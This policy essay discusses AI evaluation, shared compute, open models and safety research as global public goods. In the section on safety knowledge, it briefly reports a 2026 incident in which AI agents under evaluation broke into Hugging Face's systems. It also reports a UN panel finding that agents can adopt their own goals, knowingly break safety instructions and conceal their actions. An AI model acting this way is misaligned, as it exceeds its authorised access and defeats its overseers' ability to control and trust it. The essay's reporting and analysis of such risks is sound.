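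Companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products, and the scientific panel wants stronger outside evaluation and common standards, The Next Web reports. The panel also favours continuous assessment over one-off tests, according to Citizen Digital. Few governments could afford to assess every major model continuously on their own. Governments could divide the models among themselves and share the results, along with test questions they withhold from developers.

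Training regulators is harder to share because it takes teachers' time, which can't be copied as course materials can, and officials who learn to test AI may leave for companies that pay more. There is still some demand for it. Fourteen countries, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Guinea, India and Rwanda, had nominated institutions to a UN-linked capacity-building network by the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Exchanges between specialists require even less organization. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in Shanghai that Chinese and American experts should compare their best practices before their governments try to reach agreement, which he called "safety in parallel".

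## The case for shared development infrastructure

A regulator in Lagos can copy a test from Nairobi at almost no cost. But a company in Lagos that wants to build a medical chatbot in Yoruba needs recordings of Yoruba speech, a model to start from and processors, and the processors can't be copied. Supporters of shared infrastructure want governments to help provide all three. They argue that private suppliers charge too much and neglect unprofitable uses.

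### High fixed costs and few suppliers

Training a single large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million, according to Stinckwich and colleagues, while serving one more user costs very little. If a model costs $300 million to train and $2 a year to serve to each user, a company with a million users must charge each of them $302 to cover its costs in the first year. A company with 100 million users can charge $5. A newcomer would have to sell at a loss until it was nearly as big as its rival, which is why few firms enter the market.

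The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that calls for public investment in AI, says that large firms use feedback from their customers to improve their systems, which widens their lead. It expects AI companies to act like the owners of search engines and app stores, who attracted customers and then raised prices or cut quality once it was hard to leave.

High prices also waste value. If the large company charges $20 per pupil, a school that would gain $10 from each account will not buy any, even though serving each pupil would cost only $2, so $8 of value per pupil is lost. The school would buy access to a publicly funded model priced at $2, with taxpayers covering the $300 million.

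Competition weakens this argument, and some companies already give capable models away. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with less compute than many American laboratories use, and released it openly. But a company that publishes one model can keep the next one to itself. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, therefore recommends that governments ensure at least one fully open model always stays close to the best proprietary ones.

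### Where the compute is

Compute is concentrated in a few countries as well as a few firms. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, most of them in the global North, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. Africa and Latin America, where about a quarter of the world's people live, together have 3 per cent of AI computing capacity. Less reliable figures from a panel discussion, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, put Brazil's share at 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power.

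The UN Advisory Body found that no developing country had any of the top 100 computing clusters in 2024, but that picture is now out of date. By February 2026, India was planning to deploy more than 38,000 graphics chips for AI as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

A map of data centres does not show who can use them, since a researcher in Accra can rent processors in Frankfurt. That researcher may lack money rather than a nearby machine. But renting exposes the researcher to the supplier's prices and to the laws of the country where the machine is. Brookings notes that much of the data people produce in the global South already goes abroad for processing because the infrastructure is missing at home.

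### Uses that no buyer will fund

One policymaker interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues gave the example of Pacific Island languages with only a few thousand speakers. Knowledge of them has "basically no market value", so companies have little reason to collect it. If a set of recordings cost $500,000 and the language had 5,000 speakers, a company would have to recover $100 from each speaker.

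The speakers may be too poor to pay that, or the company may expect rivals to copy the recordings as soon as it publishes them. Public funding would help with both problems. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend treating the collection of local-language data as infrastructure with lasting budgets, rather than as a series of short projects.

Volunteers can do some of this work. In Mozilla's Common Voice project, people contribute speech in many languages and dedicate it to the public domain. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it as one of the cleanest examples of people producing AI training data together. But volunteers are easier to find for a language with millions of speakers online than for one with 5,000 speakers on scattered islands.

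### Roads and libraries

One set of recordings could support a clinic's telephone line, a reading app and a service for farmers. The Public AI Network compares AI with railways, electricity and libraries for this reason, and describes infrastructure as "shared means to many ends". The people who build a road do not know which businesses will open along it. Many of those who benefit never deal with the road's owner, who therefore cannot charge them. A toll that maximises the owner's income will also keep away some drivers whose trips are worth more than they cost. Free or cheap access lets more people try things, and some of what they make is useful to others.

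DHIS2, an open-source system for managing health information, is a working example of shared infrastructure. Health ministries in more than 70 countries use it, and each can adapt it without asking permission. However, Stinckwich and colleagues cite research showing that designing DHIS2 for users worldwide can work against local needs, and that donors' priorities may overshadow those of remote communities.

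The comparison with roads and libraries works better for data and models than for compute, since teams that share a cluster have to queue. Libraries manage a similar problem with popular books through due dates and waiting lists. Supporters of public AI mostly argue from such analogies and have few measurements of how much downstream value a shared computing centre creates.

Three proposals draw on these arguments, and they would give people different things.

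| Proposal | What it would supply | Who would control it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | Compute, data, models and finished services | Public bodies answerable to citizens | Everyone, free or at cost |
| AI as digital public goods | Openly licensed models, data and software | The maintainers control the official version, and users control their own copies | Anyone with the skills and machines to run it |
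| Compute as a commons | Time on pooled processors | The users, under rules they make themselves | Members of the group |

### Public AI

The Public AI Network asks for public access, public accountability and "permanent public goods", meaning resources with secure funding that no company can later take private. Sieker and colleagues similarly consider an AI system public to the extent that it is open, serves a public purpose and is under public control. Public control distinguishes public AI from a free commercial product. A company may offer an excellent model to everyone at no charge, but users have no say if the company changes the terms.

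Few projects pass on all counts, so Sieker and colleagues rank them on a "gradient of publicness" with six levels:

1. commercial components that anyone can use, such as PyTorch, the programming library that Meta released;
2. commercial platforms that also serve public goals, such as Hugging Face's site for sharing models;
3. public computing centres, such as the European Union's AI Factories;
4. publicly funded data and tools, such as Common Voice;
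5. fully open systems that rely on commercial compute, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model;
6. systems with public data, models and compute, such as Spain's Alia.

Even the top level depends partly on private firms. A companion article, also titled *Public AI*, acknowledges that governments cannot avoid relying on the few companies that design and manufacture chips. It identifies fewer obstacles to public provision of data and models, and recommends investing in all three layers together, since a public computer is more useful if people train open models on it.

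The goals of public AI are harder to reconcile. The companion article advises governments not to build infrastructure that competes with commercial systems, but it also calls for a public "capstone" model as close as possible to the frontier. Keeping a model near the frontier requires continued spending to keep up with the leading companies' progress. The article's other suggestion, small models for particular tasks such as public services, would cost governments much less.

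Governments could attach conditions to the use of public machines. A team that trained a model on a public cluster might have to publish the weights and document the data. Such rules would stop a company from using public compute to build a private product. A government could still use its control of the machines to favour its own views, so public AI needs oversight from outside the ministry that runs it.

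### AI as digital public goods

The label "digital public good" comes from the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up in 2019. Its standard has nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership (which need not be public), documentation, respect for privacy, relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals and a design that avoids harm. In early 2026 the alliance's registry held 241 verified entries, most of them software.

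The registry has categories for software, data, content and AI systems but none for processors. Writing as the Alliance's director of AI in *Toward public interest AI*, Gimpel treats infrastructure and funding as "public resources for AI" that can help people develop digital public goods. Others use "digital public goods" more loosely. According to Digital Watch, the proposed Indian platform Maitri would share compute, data and models "as digital public goods".

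Stinckwich and colleagues examined why so few AI systems qualify, in a study that the UN University published in June 2026. The Asian Development Bank commissioned and funded the study. The researchers held a workshop with 25 participants, reviewed the literature and interviewed 21 experts from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. They then surveyed 37 experts in January and February 2026 to see whether the interviewees' views were more widely shared.

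Stinckwich and colleagues write in their summary that "very few" AI systems meet the standard, while the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, states in a foreword that none has formal recognition. The two statements probably differ because a handful of submissions had only tentative approval.

Training data is a large part of the difficulty. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires developers to release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. A hospital cannot publish patients' records to meet such a test, and many developers do not know exactly where their data came from or who owns it. A working group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF proposed that developers who cannot release everything should offer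 samples, synthetic data or instructions for applying for access. Stinckwich and colleagues think the rules may still fit poorly with how most public-interest systems are built.

Licensing is another problem. Some developers use "responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance or disinformation, but the open-source definition does not allow restrictions on use. Companies often write their own terms. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for instance, requires very large platforms to ask for separate permission. It is also unclear whether copyright covers model weights. If it does not, an ordinary open-source licence might be unenforceable.

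The requirement to do no harm was easier to apply to conventional software than to AI. Most harm occurs when someone deploys an AI system, and the developer of an open model may never learn who has adapted it or removed its safeguards. The working group wanted applicants to supply test results, a risk assessment and a guide to responsible use. Small teams may struggle to produce all of these, so a standard meant to widen access could favour the organisations with the most resources.

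The survey asked respondents to rate what matters in an AI digital public good. Respondents from countries less ready for AI rated being free of charge at 4.46 out of 5, against 3.79 elsewhere. Across all respondents, being free of charge scored lowest, at 4.03, and free access without interference from third parties scored highest, at 4.70. The averages imply that only about 13 people were in the less-ready group. The researchers recruited by email and on LinkedIn, so the survey is better evidence of what some specialists think than of what countries want. The same caution applies to their finding that respondents who rated open source highly tended to rate public benefit lower.

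Because open release does little for people without processors, Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a strategy for access to compute, for running and adapting models as well as for developing them. It has four parts:

- new or larger public facilities, with mandates to serve developing countries;
- money from development banks and donors for institutions in poorer countries;
- priority for public-interest projects, with published criteria and independent review;
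- open standards and contracts that let users move their work elsewhere and keep control of their data and models.

The recommendation has no budget or named institution to carry it out. It would also give development banks a larger role, and a development bank paid for the study. That is a reason to look for independent support, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong. The public AI white paper, which Gimpel wrote with three others, also calls for public compute, so the two proposals have some of the same backers.

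### Compute as a commons

Both proposals leave open how to divide scarce processor time. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a similar problem in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Ostrom showed that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules, whereas many real communities had looked after shared resources for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state.

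Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lived arrangements tend to follow. Garrido-Merchán applies them to AI, and a hypothetical cluster owned by universities in four countries shows what they would mean for compute:

| Ostrom's principle | A rule for the shared cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only staff and students of member universities may submit jobs |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contribution | Each university's hours depend on what it pays or the engineers it lends |
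| Users can change the rules | Members vote each year on how to divide the hours |
| Monitoring by or for the users | Every member can see who ran which jobs |
| Graduated sanctions | A team that breaks the rules loses a week's access, then a term's |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel of users rules on complaints within days |
| Government recognition of the right to organise | The four governments accept the cooperative as a legal body |
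| Several layers of organisation | Each campus handles small requests, and a regional council handles large ones |

Under these rules, the researchers who need the machine decide who gets to use it. Existing public programmes do not give users this control. Garrido-Merchán calls the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data, a "quasi-commons" because administrators decide who is eligible and how much time they receive. The European Union's supercomputing programme fits Ostrom's last principle well, because its national centres operate under a European body, but its users do not govern it either.

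Compute also differs from an ocean fishery because a data centre's owner can deny anyone access. Garrido-Merchán therefore sees private control as the default for compute and expects that people will have to create and defend any shared pool. Persuading somebody to pay for a shared cluster and then give up control of it is harder than protecting it from outsiders.

A cooperative can easily meter the processor time each member uses, which should help with monitoring, but it may still be unable to tell whether the resulting model is safe or breaks the cooperative's rules. Lovén (2026) points out in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that Ostrom's principles assume monitoring is easy, and that this assumption holds less well for opaque models.

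Lovén also warns against sharing only one layer. If a model's weights are open but compute is private, only those with processors can audit it, and if compute is public but the models are closed, whoever runs the cooperative becomes the new gatekeeper. Lovén suggests cooperatives that make open weights a condition of access. People without access to the universities' cluster could then still benefit from models its members trained.

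Some groups can train a model together without sharing machines. In federated learning, for example, each hospital in a group trains a copy of a model on its own patients' records and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model. The coordinator averages the changes and returns an improved model, and the hospitals repeat the process. The records never leave the hospitals, and each hospital supplies its own compute. This helps institutions with private data and some processors, but not a clinic that has neither.

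The three proposals can conflict in practice. Garrido-Merchán's leading example of a model built in common is BLOOM, a multilingual model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public French supercomputer. But BLOOM has a responsible AI licence, which limits harmful use, and Stinckwich and colleagues say such licences do not meet the standard for digital public goods. A community that wants to govern how people use its model may therefore have to give up the digital public good label.

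### Hardware that dates quickly

A road can carry traffic for decades, but a processor may be poor value after five years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A $100 million cluster that lasts five years costs $20 million a year before staff and power, while a $100 million road that lasts 40 years costs $2.5 million a year before repairs. Comparing clusters to roads can therefore mislead a finance ministry. A donor that pays for the first set of chips but not the second may leave a country with an expensive, outdated cluster.

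Computing hardware ages quickly, which is a stronger objection to owning a cluster alone than to sharing one. Processors lose value whether or not anyone uses them, so idle time wastes money. If four universities each need a cluster for three months a year and can take turns, one cluster can serve all four. Governments can also rent compute, or buy it together to get a better price. Panellists at the discussion on a global alliance for AI suggested learning about coordinated purchasing from Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Portable software, which Stinckwich and colleagues recommend, would let users move to newer machines.

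Data keeps its value for longer than processors do. A good collection of Wolof speech could train several generations of models if somebody maintains it. Models fall in between, and Stinckwich and colleagues cite research suggesting that open ones are often short-lived. A fund could therefore treat processors as a running cost and save its long-term investment for data.

### Money that could go to health and education

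If the government of a poor country spends $10 million on processors, it cannot spend that money on nurses or teachers. The benefits of a computing centre are also less certain than those of vaccination, because they depend on what people manage to build with it.

Supporters can reply that shared compute is partly for health and education. A model that answers patients in their own language might help an overstretched clinic, and adapting a small model costs far less than training a large one. Some contributions, such as spare computer time donated by a technology company, would not otherwise reach a hospital because they cannot be used to pay nurses.

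These replies support projects with a clear use, but they do little to justify a government buying a cluster mainly to have one. The companion article on public AI itself criticises national strategies that measure success by the number of processors acquired. Stinckwich and colleagues propose that funders renew support only after regular reports on how many people a system reaches, what it costs and what harm it has done. With such reports, a health ministry could compare a Wolof advice line with the same sum spent on nurses by counting the patients who reached care in time, but it could not make that comparison for a cluster with no planned users.

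## The case for safety research and scientific knowledge

A published finding about how to make models safer can serve every developer in the world at once, for as long as people build models of that kind, whereas a processor can serve only one team at a time and is soon out of date. Some would therefore reserve the term "global public good" for knowledge, and treat staff, institutions and computers as means of producing or applying it.

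### Why knowledge fits the definition

Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and finds a fix. Any number of developers can then use that fix.

It is also hard to keep others from using the result. A company can patent a technique or keep it secret for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to influence the whole field eventually, because AI researchers have usually shared their papers and code. If developers adopt a discovery, people who use their models benefit too, even if they never hear of it.

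A laboratory that funds safety research gets only a small part of its value. If the research costs $20 million and saves 21 developers, including the laboratory, $5 million each in accidents, it is worth $105 million in total but only $5 million to the laboratory, less than the research costs. A patent on the resulting safety technique would let the laboratory charge the other 20 developers, but any that refused to pay would go on releasing faulty models, exposing the public to accidents that the technique could have prevented. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest that AI safety may be "underfunded by default" because it is a public good.

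Much knowledge about AI begins as a trade secret. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), and they make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards. What they learn becomes a public good only once somebody publishes it. Governments that accept the case for sharing this knowledge therefore have to fund open research, require companies to disclose more, or both.

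### The Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. The third meeting took place in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

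In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists justify the term by the global nature of the risks. If people lose control of advanced AI or use it maliciously, the results could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The scientists do not discuss rivalry or excludability, but their good passes both tests, since a world without AI catastrophes is safer for everyone in it. That good is safety itself, however, and research is only one of the means they recommend:

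- National safety authorities would work through an international body to agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies.
- Developers of models above certain capability thresholds would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
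- Governments, philanthropists and companies would finance independent research on safety and verification through a series of global funds.

The first two measures require trained officials, so the scientists also want states to have some institutional capacity. They ask governments to give their AI safety institutes enough resources.

Research on verification would help states check each other's claims. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain capability without an approved safety case. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but would not want foreign inspectors to see its own companies' secrets. The scientists suggest outside audits, software that records what happened during training, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for example, keep a tamper-proof count of the computation it had done without revealing the data.

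Such a method is little use if only one side trusts it. The scientists therefore recommend that international teams develop the methods and try to break them, and that many governments share the cost. One rich country could afford to do all the research alone, but its rivals would have reason to distrust the resulting methods. This case for joint provision doesn't depend on free riding.

Published versions of the statement differ on how much to spend. In an archived copy, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. In the version Gardels printed in the Noema magazine article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the target is one third. If global spending were $90 billion a year, one third would be $30 billion, but some governments might consider 5 per cent, or $4.5 billion, a significant fraction.

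The scientists also want states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, apart from their competition over AI capabilities. That is difficult when the same research advances both safety and capabilities.

### The Manhattan Declaration

Two weeks after the Venice meeting, 21 researchers and policy experts signed a broader declaration following an event at UN headquarters in New York, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson sponsored it, and the signatories included both co-chairs of the UN Advisory Body on AI.

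*The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with the "urgent need for a shared global understanding of AI capabilities, opportunities, and risks". Its ten points include international research cooperation, open science, and participation by researchers regardless of location or institution. The signatories promise to lend their expertise to governments and the UN.

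In the declaration, the phrase "global public good" appears only in the third point, "Fostering AI as a global public good", where the good is AI itself. That point is about building systems that benefit humanity, support the Sustainable Development Goals and respect human rights. Blomquist and colleagues write that the declaration identifies scientific knowledge as the public good, which summarises its general purpose rather than its wording. Bengio has since used the term in the wider sense too, arguing in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) that the world should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good because such AI could help weak actors cause chaos, concentrate power among strong ones, or escape human control.

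The knowledge the declaration describes covers much more than preventing catastrophes. The UN panel reports, for instance, that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. A health ministry in Peru could learn from this to arrange treatment before buying the software. The Venice statement proposes no funding for findings of this kind.

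The declaration also requires a wider range of researchers. A few well-equipped laboratories in California might discover how to detect a deceptive model, but they can't determine from there how AI affects jobs elsewhere. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to the UN panel, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. A government elsewhere that relied on the American figures alone could prepare for problems its own workers don't face.

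### A joint laboratory for safety

In 2023, Ho and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, proposed an institution for joint safety research. Their AI Safety Project would recruit leading scientists and give them computing power, engineers and access to companies' most advanced models. They modelled it on CERN and ITER, the international fusion project, but thought it need not be an intergovernmental organisation. They expected the United States, the United Kingdom, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and wanted broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world would use its findings.

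The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. As an incentive to join, members could jointly own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them at low prices. The safety findings would be a public good, and the other inventions would be a club good that helps fund the safety research.

Ho and colleagues saw two main difficulties. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems they need to understand, although joint appointments could limit the damage. Companies might also refuse to share their models, for fear that outsiders would copy them. Researchers can do some work, such as testing models and trying to provoke unwanted behavior, through the same kind of online access that customers have. Interpretability researchers need the models' weights, though older and less sensitive models may be good enough.

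Access to closed models was still a problem for independent researchers in 2026, and more money alone would not solve it. The UN panel describes tools that use a model's internal activity to assess whether it is being honest. Independent researchers could check such a tool on a closed model only if the company gave them deeper access than it gives its customers.

Governments have endorsed cooperation on safety research in more modest forms. In May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed in Seoul that they would coordinate to advance the science of AI safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 refers to a Trusted AI Commons, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes as a voluntary platform for technical resources and best practices. Such a platform can distribute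 a good test, but someone still has to pay to develop it. The UN panel found in July 2026 that few organisations had invested enough in the realistic simulated environments needed to test AI agents. These environments cost more to build than a set of quiz questions.

### Two bodies that assess the evidence

Shared assessments of existing research are further along than the proposed laboratory. Two international groups now produce them, and Bengio has a leading role in both.

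| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a series of reports on general-purpose AI | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 established the panel to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Membership | More than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40 experts from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity |
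| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
| Latest output | Second full report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026; briefs on loss of control in September and capacity-building in November |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and the state of safeguards. The experts had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It makes no specific policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*). It has 220 pages and 1,451 references (BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). By comparison, Ho and colleagues note that a recent assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on 14,000 scientific papers. They warned in 2023 that there was relatively little research on the risks of advanced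 AI for such a body to summarise.

The UN panel has a broader subject and a mandate from the whole General Assembly. The United States and China each have only two experts on the panel, although their companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. African countries have eight in total. According to Mila, the panel's next annual report is due before the second UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027.

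An annual report can be too slow. The UN Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. Its thematic briefs are quicker. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face. By 21 September the panel had published an assessment, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The assessment is close to a textbook public good, because any company that runs agents can now look for the same weaknesses without suffering the same accident.

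Mistakes in a shared assessment can spread just as widely. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, and expects policies based on the panel's report to repeat this omission. The criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report, which attributes many decisions to private firms. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report also identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

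Political pressure is another danger. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Ho and colleagues had foreseen that broad representation could make scientific agreement harder to reach. Having two assessments may help, but they are less independent than they look, because Bengio leads both. He also took part in the Venice meeting, sponsored the Manhattan Declaration and co-wrote the proposal for the AI Safety Project.

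### Countries without the staff to use research

A ministry with no AI engineers will get little from a paper on interpretability. If governments paid only for published research, most of the direct benefit might go to countries that were already ahead.

When a developer adopts a published safety method, it protects its users everywhere, whether or not their governments have read the research. This works for faults that developers can find and have reason to correct, but less well for failures that appear only in local languages or hospitals. For that reason, the panel recommends local testing in its November brief.

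Local testing is also much cheaper than the original research. Suppose a method for testing models costs $50 million to develop. A country might then need $600,000 a year for a few specialists and paid access to the models, and it would not need a data centre. If 100 countries did this, they would spend $60 million a year between them, more than the method cost to develop. But many could cover their own costs. If 40 needed help, donors would have to provide $24 million a year, which they could treat as ordinary development aid without having to show that each country's testing team was a global public good.

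This reply suits the Venice statement better than the Manhattan Declaration. A few expert teams can develop a method for verifying a training run, provided enough countries take part for it to be trusted, but a shared understanding of AI's effects has to come from the places where people use it. The UN panel reports that the evidence so far comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. It also cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Researchers in Dakar who study how a chatbot performs in Wolof are producing some of the missing knowledge, and they need salaries and some computing power. Anyone who regards that knowledge as the public good has a reason to help pay for both.

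## Objections to the label and the alternatives proposed

Supporters of collective provision disagree about which parts of AI are global public goods, and some critics would rather not use the term at all. Most of these critics were writing about vaccines, climate change or the UN in general, but many of their arguments also apply to AI.

Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, argue that the term "global public good" is better for persuading people than for analysing a problem. They point out that most of the goods given this label are abstractions. Everyone can enjoy health without taking any from others, but a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at once and a hospital can turn people away. Kaul and colleagues had dealt with this by calling abstract conditions such as peace "final" public goods and the concrete services that lead to them "intermediate" ones. Long and Woolley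 regard this as a sleight of hand, because it makes a peacekeeping mission a global public good merely because peace is one. If safe AI is a global public good, the same reasoning would extend the label to a rack of processors in Nairobi.

Long and Woolley would rather analyse each problem by its cause. If a company charges a high price for a model that costs little to share, the problem is a natural monopoly, and a government might regulate the price. If a faulty model harms people who never bought it, the problem is an externality, and a government might make the developer liable. Joint funding is not the obvious answer to either problem.

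### Blurred responsibility

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most capable models, so it is fairly clear who should make them safe. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken this expectation, because every country that benefits would seem to owe a share of the cost. They also fear that companies will do less safety research if they have to pay for it and then give the results away.

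If an international fund pays $20 million for pre-release tests that a company would otherwise have to pay for itself, the public has mainly saved the company that money. The leading developers can afford such sums. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would take just over three days to spend $350 million, the UN Advisory Body's low estimate of what the world needs each year for AI capacity.

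Long and Woolley make a similar complaint about the economist Charles Kindleberger, who wrote that the world sometimes gets too little economic stability because of free riding, rather than domination or exploitation by powerful interests. They object that this places too little blame on the powerful. An analyst of AI would make the same mistake by blaming an accident on weak international cooperation when a company had skipped its tests to beat a rival.

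The best reply is that the term "global public good" describes who benefits and leaves open who should pay. A stable climate benefits everyone, but the UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Governments could likewise agree that safe AI is good for everyone and still make developers pay to test their own models. Blomquist and colleagues add that negotiating a treaty wastes time when a single organisation can do the work. On that view, developers should repair their own models, and governments should agree on a common form for reporting incidents.

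This answers the objection in principle, but Blomquist and colleagues cite an account of the Paris climate negotiations in which powerful states pushed to reduce legally binding commitments that mattered to smaller and more vulnerable states.

### Inequality treated as a market failure

In 2020, more than 100 countries sponsored a proposal for the World Health Assembly to call COVID-19 vaccines a global public good. The final resolution instead applied the term to "extensive immunization". Nivedita Saksena, in a 2021 article that Blomquist and colleagues cite, argues that the term is useful for rallying support but a poor guide to sharing vaccines fairly.

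In the standard theory, public goods are scarce because of free riding, and the remedy is for governments to pay. Saksena points out that COVID-19 vaccines were scarce instead because companies held the patents and manufacturing know-how, and rich countries had bought doses in advance. By September 2020, countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had bought more than half of the expected supply. If governments had followed the theory, they would have had more money to buy vaccines, but the companies would still have controlled production and prices.

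Persad and Emanuel, in *Can COVID-19 Vaccines Be Global Public Goods?*, also reject the label as "inaccurate and counterproductive", but they still consider worldwide access to vaccines an ethical imperative.

Postcolonial critics go further and argue that such language has served powerful states. Their work is mostly about climate change, and Blomquist and colleagues summarise it as arguing that international rules that look neutral can impose the same duties on countries that contributed very unequally to a problem. The poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. A uniform rule on AI testing could have a similar effect if a start-up in Accra had to buy the same certificate as a large company in California. Timcke argues that reducing inequality requires first understanding its causes, and that the UN Advisory Body "tiptoes around"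 the role of capital in determining who gains from AI.

COVAX, the international facility for buying and sharing COVID-19 vaccines, shows how a pooled scheme can fail in a shortage. According to *The Failure of COVAX* (2024), it missed its own targets, and poorer countries got vaccines largely by buying them on the world market, where the ones they bought were usually less effective. The paper criticizes the facility's advance market commitment, a promise to buy vaccines for poorer countries once companies had developed them. Such a promise can persuade a company to make something it otherwise wouldn't, but it does little for a buyer competing with richer ones for the same doses. An international fund that tried to buy scarce AI hardware could face the same problem.

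One response to the charge that the label displaces justice comes from Kaul, who argued in an interview on the podcast Devpolicy Talks that money for global public goods must be "new and additional" to aid. Kaul reasoned that aid rests on moral concern for the poor, while public goods rest on shared self-interest. Used this way, the label adds self-interest as a reason to pay without replacing moral concern. For example, a finance minister unmoved by fairness might still fund a laboratory in Nairobi that finds faults in software used in the minister's own country.

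But governments have not kept the two budgets separate. The same interview covers what the podcast calls the "chronic diversion" of aid money to global public goods. A government that funded frontier safety research from its aid budget could claim to be helping the whole world while spending less on the poor, which is close to what the justice critics fear.

### Falling prices

If AI becomes cheap fast enough, poor countries may not need a fund to get it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18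 months later, a newer model matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

Suppose a health ministry's advice line uses $1 million worth of AI this year. At the average rate of price decline, the same use would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. The decline slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold two years later. But even a fivefold annual decline would make a ten-year subsidy for access look wasteful. Some users will not need to rent a model at all. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

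Supporters of markets can also cite Long and Woolley, who warn that a market failure does not prove governments would do better. Governments can be short-sighted and badly informed too.

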